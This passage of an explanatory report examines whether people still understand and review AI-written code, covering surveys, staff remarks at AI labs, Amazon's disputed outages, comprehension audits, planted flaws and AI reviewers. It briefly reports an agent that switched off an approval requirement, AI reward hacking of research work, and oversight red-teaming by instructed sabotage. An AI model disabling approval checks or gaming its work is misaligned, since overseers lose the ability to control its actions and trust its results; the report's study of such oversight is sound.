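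Deadlines lead some people to accept the risk knowingly. One interviewee said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt there was no choice but to carry on. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who approved code they didn't fully understand tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

Developers can more easily put off understanding code when it runs. Another person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described running the code and moving on if it worked, then being unable to restructure it later. Running the code does catch some flaws. The stored table of answers would fail on one of the first real baskets, but the function with the missing equals sign could run for months before a customer with a basket of exactly 100 complained.

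One interviewee thought people would stop worrying, as they did with compilers, which translate a program into instructions the processor can run. Programmers once checked that output by hand, but most no longer look at it. Compilers follow fixed rules about what a program means, but an agent has to interpret a request that may be vague, so even a perfectly reliable agent could misread the discount rule.

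Some teams hand code that nobody understands back to the AI agent to diagnose and repair, then run the tests. In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build such agents, 54% rated this practice effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices they assessed. The interviewees and respondents have reason to speak well of agents, which makes their complaints fairly credible, but they may use agents far more heavily than most developers do.

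In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label the claims in 3,100 Reddit threads and web articles about code review. They then assembled the claims into a theory to explain how AI changes review.

The first cause is again volume, with writers describing reviewers who skim to keep up and lose the motivation to do the job well. They also said that AI-written code looks polished, so reviewers lower their guard, and that nobody can explain why it is the way it is, so reviewers have to reconstruct the intent before judging whether the code fulfils it. The theory also includes a vicious circle in which people who review superficially learn less about the codebase and so become worse at reviewing the next change.

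Some writers described reviewers as too trusting, but others said they read AI-written code with more suspicion than a colleague's. Agarwal and colleagues propose that such scepticism makes people read more closely and catch more problems.

The researchers present these claims as hypotheses. The collection shows what people argue but doesn't measure how often the things they describe happen. It overrepresents enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell, and an AI may have written some of the documents. The researchers' analysis of GitHub also complicates the story of steady decline, since the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026.

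### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI say

Some people at companies that make coding agents say they have largely stopped reading code. Their statements describe their own experiences or impressions and don't measure what happens across a company.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* collects several of these reports. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He also thinks his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that the models drive. A second OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of the company's GPT-6 Astra model to read what the first copy produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

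roon also expects many developers to admit openly that they don't fully understand the code they submit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy" on understanding their own AI-generated code*. In this prediction, the resulting failures will be harder to debug than usual, but people will still fix them in the end.

An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and puts the company at step 3, moving towards step 4. *Comprehension Audits* summarises step 3 as automated development in which people step in only for exceptions and automatic reviews provide part of the protection.

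Other statements do not show that developers have stopped reviewing code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore", as Hvylya reports, but someone who never edits code can still read every diff. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for OpenAI's Codex agent, said that reviewing code had replaced writing it as his team's slowest step, according to ShiftMag's *OpenAI Shares How They're Turning Engineers into AI Team Leads*. This implies that the team was still reviewing code.

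*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) discusses posts in which Steinberger, a developer, described running about 100 Codex agents at once without stopping to read their code. He wrote the posts before he joined OpenAI, so they aren't evidence of how OpenAI works.

All these people have an interest in showing that agents can do a lot, but admitting that they have lost track of their own work is poor advertising. Their statements are good evidence that some skilled engineers at these companies approve or use code they haven't read. They don't show how common this is, or what flaws have got through as a result.

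### The outages at Amazon

A company incident could show how a reviewer missed a flaw if the company released the code, the review and the cause of the failure. Amazon hasn't released all three for the best-known recent case, a series of outages at the company, and it disputes much of the reporting.

Two outages hit Amazon's shopping site in early March 2026. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages*, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, puts the losses at 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. It says that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to the first outage and that the second followed a change released without the formal approval process.

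Dave Treadwell, the head of Amazon's e-commerce services, then reportedly announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers would have to document each change in an internal approval tool, get two people to review it, and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules.

The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an Amazon meeting about the outages. The first version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting, Fortune (2026) reports. A briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*.

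An earlier dispute concerned a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The Financial Times linked it to Kiro, another of the company's AI coding tools, according to The Indian Express article *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages linked to AI coding tools*.

Amazon answered the reports in two public statements, one on the AWS interruption and one on the shopping-site outages.

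| What the press reported | What Amazon says |
|---|---|
| Kiro was behind the AWS interruption | A person had misconfigured access controls, and the problem affected one service in one region |
| AI-assisted changes contributed to the shopping-site outages | Only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Some engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes | It introduced no new approval rules for engineers who use AI |
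| A 90-day reset requires two reviewers on critical systems | Its statement on the outages doesn't mention the reset |

Amazon denies making a rule specifically for people who use AI. That denial is compatible with the reset, because the reported two-reviewer rule covers changes to critical systems whether a person or an AI wrote them. Amazon did confirm that it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the AWS interruption.

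In the one outage that Amazon links to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer seems to have accepted the advice without enough checking, which looks like automation bias, but by Amazon's account there was no AI-written code to review. If the internal documents are right about 5 March, that change skipped the approval process, so no reviewer had a chance to catch the flaw. Neither outage is a documented case of someone reading harmful AI-written code and approving it.

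Requiring two reviewers also helps less than one might expect, because some flaws are hard for everyone to catch. If each reviewer catches 60% of flaws and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. But if half the flaws are obvious and always caught, and each reviewer independently catches 20% of the rest, each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 68%. The second reviewer would add more if the two looked for different things, such as one comparing the change with the task and the other testing unusual inputs.

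In October 2026, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to put outcomes ahead of tools, as Terkowitz (2026) announced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The change might relieve some of the pressure to use AI for its own sake, but it doesn't require code review.

### Why people can't report the flaws they miss

A survey can give a rough picture of developers' review habits, since developers know whether they usually open the diff or ask a colleague for help. But people tend to present themselves well, even anonymously, so the 52% who say they carefully review most or all of an agent's code may be an overestimate, and the 50% who admit to approving code they don't fully understand may be an underestimate.

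Reviewers have no such access to the flaws they miss, and their confidence is little help, as Dissanayake and colleagues found.

People can misjudge even things that are easier to observe, such as how fast they work. In a METR trial cited by Wu and colleagues, experienced open-source developers using tools from early 2025 believed AI had made them faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

Managers often lack the data too. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey, only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach customers, and 24% said they track no code review measures. Most companies therefore couldn't say whether their reviewers miss more flaws than they used to.

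Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by giving survey respondents a set of flawed and sound changes to review. The 51% who find problems in plausible-looking code hard to spot might miss more flaws than the others, or fewer if they find the task hard because they look more closely.

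## Proposals for auditing, testing or replacing human review

If reviewers can't report the flaws they miss, someone else has to measure how well they review. Auditors could question people about work they have approved, or a company could insert known flaws into code under ordinary review and count how many reviewers miss. Some researchers would rather have agents check each other's work than rely on human reviewers.

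### How a comprehension audit works

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes an oral examination for staff at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The examination covers a "contribution", which Bodkin and colleagues define as a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which somebody is accountable, such as a new training method or a completed experiment. A contribution may consist of hundreds of commits across many pull requests.

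1. Auditors with long-term access to the company's code and plans choose a contribution. They may pick it at random, because it is important, or because people have been commenting on the code less than usual.
2. They study the code, its history and any records of decisions, and plan their questions. The people responsible don't yet know about the audit.
3. The auditors call a meeting at short notice. If it doesn't happen within the time allowed, the contribution goes on hold.
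4. The contributors answer questions aloud for up to about 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. If they learned something only after finishing the work, they have to say so.
5. The auditors give a grade. The company can appeal, but any restrictions stay in force in the meantime.

The required depth of understanding depends on the topic:

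| Tier | Topics |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and how the team reached its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why an AI model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can fully explain |

For each important topic, at least one contributor has to know the answer, but it needn't be the same person each time. The grade determines what happens next:

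| Grade | Typical reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone could answer on every topic | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical area, or an expert who has recently left | A deadline for closing the gap |
| Failure | A serious gap in an important area | No release of anything that depends on the work until the team closes the gap |

A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases.

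In an invented example in the paper, a team has built a program that tries out different training settings, scores each run and passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of it, people reviewed every pull request, and all the tests pass. The team lead explains the design well and says the ranking excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where that happens, the team finds that the code fills in whatever such a run didn't finish with the median of the other runs' scores. An aborted run could therefore win, nobody knows whether one has, and the team fails the audit.

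In another invented case, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result and can't justify ignoring the first run. That team passes because the engineer understands what happened and the mistake was in scientific judgement. The audit measures understanding, so passing doesn't mean the work is free of flaws or that the team would notice them.

### How many audits it takes

Auditing everything would take too long, so the auditors take a sample. Suppose that a share f of a company's contributions would fail. A randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, if the results are independent. To find at least one failure with probability D, the auditors need

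```
1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ D

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f), rounded up
```

At a failure rate of 10%, the auditors need 22 audits for a 90% chance of detecting at least one failure (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 = −2.303 / −0.105 ≈ 21.9, rounded up).

The formula assumes that auditors always recognise a failure. If a team that doesn't understand its work can sometimes convince them that it does, the chance that an audit finds a failure is f multiplied by s, the share of such teams that the auditors catch. The last column below shows the effect if they catch half.

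| Contributions that should fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance | Audits for a 90% chance if auditors catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 91 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 45 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 18 |

If the true failure rate is 10%, auditors who catch every bad case have a 90% chance of finding at least one in 22 audits, and auditors who catch half have a 68% chance. If auditors wrongly fail 5% of the teams that do understand their work, 22 audits at a company with no real failures would have a 68% chance of wrongly failing at least one team.

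A clean record is also limited evidence, because even with perfect auditors, 22 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%, at 95% confidence. If several of the audited contributions come from the same team, their results are probably related, so the sample provides less evidence than 22 independent audits would.

### What a pilot could show

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, in which a failed audit would not force the company to stop anything. Two full-time external auditors would spend about 1,000 hours in total and the company's staff about 150, not counting the time to onboard the auditors and set up their access. That comes to roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit.

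One aim is for the two auditors, grading separately, to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. This target could be too easy to meet if nearly every topic earns a pass, because two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa would correct for this chance agreement.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that if the auditors find no gaps, the pilot can't show whether the staff understand their work well or the audit is unable to detect that they don't. It can show only whether audits are practical, what they cost and whether auditors grade consistently.

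The pilot could get around this by including people who ought to fail, such as volunteers who had barely worked on the contribution they were asked about. The auditors would not know which groups these were. To find out whether audit grades are related to catching flaws, researchers would also need to give the audited teams code with seeded flaws and see whether teams with better grades catch more.

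### Cramming, conflicts of interest and blame

A team might study its code just before the meeting. Short notice limits this, and follow-up questions make rehearsed answers less useful. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it, such as records of why it made a decision. But an agent can write those records too, so a project could be well documented even if nobody understood it. Cramming does help the team understand the contribution under audit, but the auditors would then wrongly assume that it understands its other work equally well.

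Auditors may also have reasons not to find problems. Internal auditors can come under pressure before a planned release, and external auditors may depend on the company for income or continued access. The strongest remedy that Bodkin and colleagues discuss is a legal requirement for external audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. Such a requirement is some way off, and few organisations have the expertise to carry out these audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

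An audit could also make scapegoats of engineers who couldn't realistically have read everything their agents produced. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they can't control a "moral crumple zone". The proposal makes responsibility collective and doesn't let a failure count against anyone in a performance review. This may not fully protect people, because colleagues will know whose answers stopped a release. When managers have set a pace that makes understanding the code impossible, the audit helps only if a failure leads them to slow down.

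### Whether accountability makes people check more

Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to check their work more carefully if they know they may have to explain it. They cite a 1996 paper by Kathleen Mosier and others as experimental evidence that people who feel accountable check more and show less automation bias.

This research concerned aircraft cockpits, where computers calculate efficient routes and diagnose faults (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, 1996). For another report, Mosier and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which relying on the automation could lead to errors. The experimenters varied how accountable the pilots were, but this did not significantly affect their performance. Only a later analysis found a link, which was between performance and how accountable the pilots said they felt.

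A company can impose accountability but can't simply make people feel it. Pilots who feel responsible may also be more careful in general. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among participants who saw themselves as accountable, in two groups using a simulated cockpit, but the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

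*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* offers more support for accountability. In this experiment, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the experimenters had made accountable. So imposed accountability can sometimes help, at least in a short task where people can see the target. But a reviewer who feels accountable for a 700-line change may read it for longer and still not know what to test.

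### Planting flaws in ordinary work

A company can measure detection more directly by occasionally sending its reviewers a change with a deliberately planted flaw. The reviewers know the company does this, but not which changes it has altered. The company can then calculate the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch under their usual workload.

Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Managers can count misses without waiting for a real weapon to get through. The practice shows that people can be tested during live work, but not that the tests make them better at finding real threats. In the laboratory, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms.

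Planted flaws should resemble the ones that agents produce. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that would suit this in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, although they used it to test AI reviewers. They took correct changes and deleted one necessary piece from each. Sometimes the piece was a branch of the logic, so the code still ran but no longer handled one case. In the discount example, a company could delete the line in which the checkout page calls `basket_total`. Missing behaviour was also the most common problem in the real agent-written changes they studied, accounting for 76 of the 101 defective ones.

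A small number of planted flaws limits what a company can conclude. If its reviewers catch 12 of 20, the hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. A large department could review 100 planted flaws in a few months, but most individuals would need years, so the company can't fairly use the results to rank people. The results also apply only to the kinds of flaw the company planted.

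At ten minutes per change, reviewers need a little over three hours to read 20 changes with planted flaws, much less time than a single comprehension audit takes. Someone also has to prepare the flaws and check that each one breaks the program.

A bigger concern is that a planted flaw, unlike a planted picture of a weapon, is working code that could reach customers. The company should keep a list of the planted changes, hide it from reviewers, and have the merge system block every change on it, even after a reviewer approves it. That block has to be outside the agents' control, since Transluce found an agent that had switched off an approval requirement. The flawed code should also stay out of branches that other people or agents build on, and someone should confirm that it has been deleted after each test.

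Reviewers may resent being tested, especially if they spend an hour explaining a problem that a colleague planted. Telling them it was a test as soon as they give a verdict would save some of that time. Keeping the results out of performance reviews would also help, for the same reason that Tavantzis and colleagues advise against judging people by comprehension scores. Reviewers may raise more false alarms if they start to suspect that each odd line is a trick, so the company should track how often they object to ordinary changes.

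### Looking back at missed defects

Companies can also learn from real flaws. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company regularly examines a random sample of the work its AI systems have produced. For each item, the company records whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects it had, how severe they were and when someone found them. Companies would need a way to label which parts an AI wrote, because much of the work combines human and AI contributions.

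An increase in defects would suggest that oversight is falling behind. But the company can count only the defects it finds, which can make its reviewers look better than they are. Suppose 100 changes are flawed, reviewers catch 60, and users later discover half of the 40 they missed. The company then counts 80 flawed changes, 75% of them caught in review. If users discover only a quarter of the missed ones, the company counts 70, and the apparent share caught in review rises to 86%, although the reviewers did no better. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the company knows about them all, but retrospectives can reveal kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

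Bodkin and colleagues also criticize these figures for becoming available late and lacking a threshold for deciding when to stop. They discuss another of Chan and colleagues' ideas, oversight red-teaming, in which a company tells an AI to sabotage some work and checks whether the company's oversight catches the sabotage. They interpret this as mainly a test of automated oversight rather than of what people understand.

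### Replacing human reviewers with agents

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should do most code review. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. Earlier research found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and rarely catch deep logic errors. Monperrus thinks compulsory human review of AI-written code makes this worse, because people approve a growing volume of plausible code that passes its tests. The paper proposes that a separate agent check each change instead. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible, and would step in when the agent was unsure.

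The experiments on human reviewers support part of Monperrus's argument. People missed most of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and a company loses little by dropping an approval that reviewers give without reading the code. But these points don't show that agents would review code better. Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies partly on agents' scores on SWE-bench, where a change succeeds if it passes the tests. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

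Guo and colleagues tested six AI reviewers on real code changes written by agents. The reviewers were smaller or older models than GPT-5.4, which wrote most of the changes. When Llama-8B, the smallest, saw only the diff, it accepted all nine changes in one set that left out required behaviour. The researchers then gave the reviewers more information. In the table, declining to decide counts as not rejecting the change.

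| What the review was based on | Flawed changes rejected | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| An organised account of the change and its possible gaps, unchecked | 28% to 70% | 19% to 75% |
| The results of the official tests | 90% to 100% | 0% to 47% |
| Automatic checks, then Llama-8B for unresolved cases | 76% | 66% |

The unchecked account mostly raised or lowered reviewers' suspicion of all changes. With official test results, two of the six reviewers classified all 122 changes correctly, but the same tests had been used to determine which changes were flawed, so the results nearly revealed the answers. Guo and colleagues present this as an upper limit, since a team reviewing a new change has no such tests. They conclude that a reviewer's success depends less on its size than on "groundability", meaning whether an independent check can settle the disputed question.

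The last row shows how close they could get with checks that a real team could run. An AI model wrote a test from the task description and the change, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the old code because the requested behaviour was missing. For the discount, such a test might put two items at 60 in a basket and expect the checkout to charge 108. The test would fail on the old checkout, which charges 120, so the system would keep it. It would also fail on the version that never calls the new function, exposing that flaw. But the version that subtracts a flat 12 would pass, because it also charges 108 for this basket.

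The real tests had the same weakness. Changes that passed their generated test were correct only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% for the whole set, and changes that failed were flawed 82% of the time, compared with 74% overall. Most changes got no decision from the automatic checks and went to Llama-8B, which made 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. The whole system had a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.3. If 10 out of 200 changes were flawed, it would catch about 8 of them but also reject about 125 sound changes.

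These figures are only weak evidence against the best current models, because the experiment deliberately used weaker reviewers. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of AI reviewers missed only 33 of 505 confirmed cases of gamed research work and raised no false alarms on 102 honest submissions. However, other AI models had helped to confirm the cases, so any that both they and the panel overlooked were not counted.

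One of the main objections to replacing human reviewers is that models from the same family may write a flaw and then fail to notice it. Monperrus accepts this and suggests requiring several different models to agree. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If they all misread an ambiguous task in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer. A test that runs the code is a more independent check than another model's opinion, but a model that misread the task will also write the wrong test.

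### Fixing errors as they appear

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. Defenders of automation can reply that review does not have to be perfect, because a team can run the code, see what goes wrong and tell the agent to fix it.

But a team that doesn't understand its code can correct only errors that affect something it monitors. In the invented audit, an aborted run that won the ranking would look like a success, and nobody would have a reason to investigate. People usually search harder for a bug when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them, so after many rounds of fixes, most of the remaining errors may be ones that make the results look good. In research on whether an AI system is safe, such an error could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

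In an online shop, the stakes are lower and feedback is better, but still uneven. Customers may complain about a missing discount but probably won't report being undercharged. Correcting errors later makes most sense where they do little harm and someone will notice them quickly, which is also where Monperrus's case for dropping human review is strongest.

A company could test whether AI reviewers can replace human ones by giving the same planted flaws to each group separately. Suppose the AI reviewers catch 80 out of 100 and the people catch 60. The value of keeping the people depends on how many of the AI's 20 missed flaws they catch. If they catch 12, removing them lets 12 more flaws through. If they catch only one or two, the company could reasonably save their time for riskier changes.
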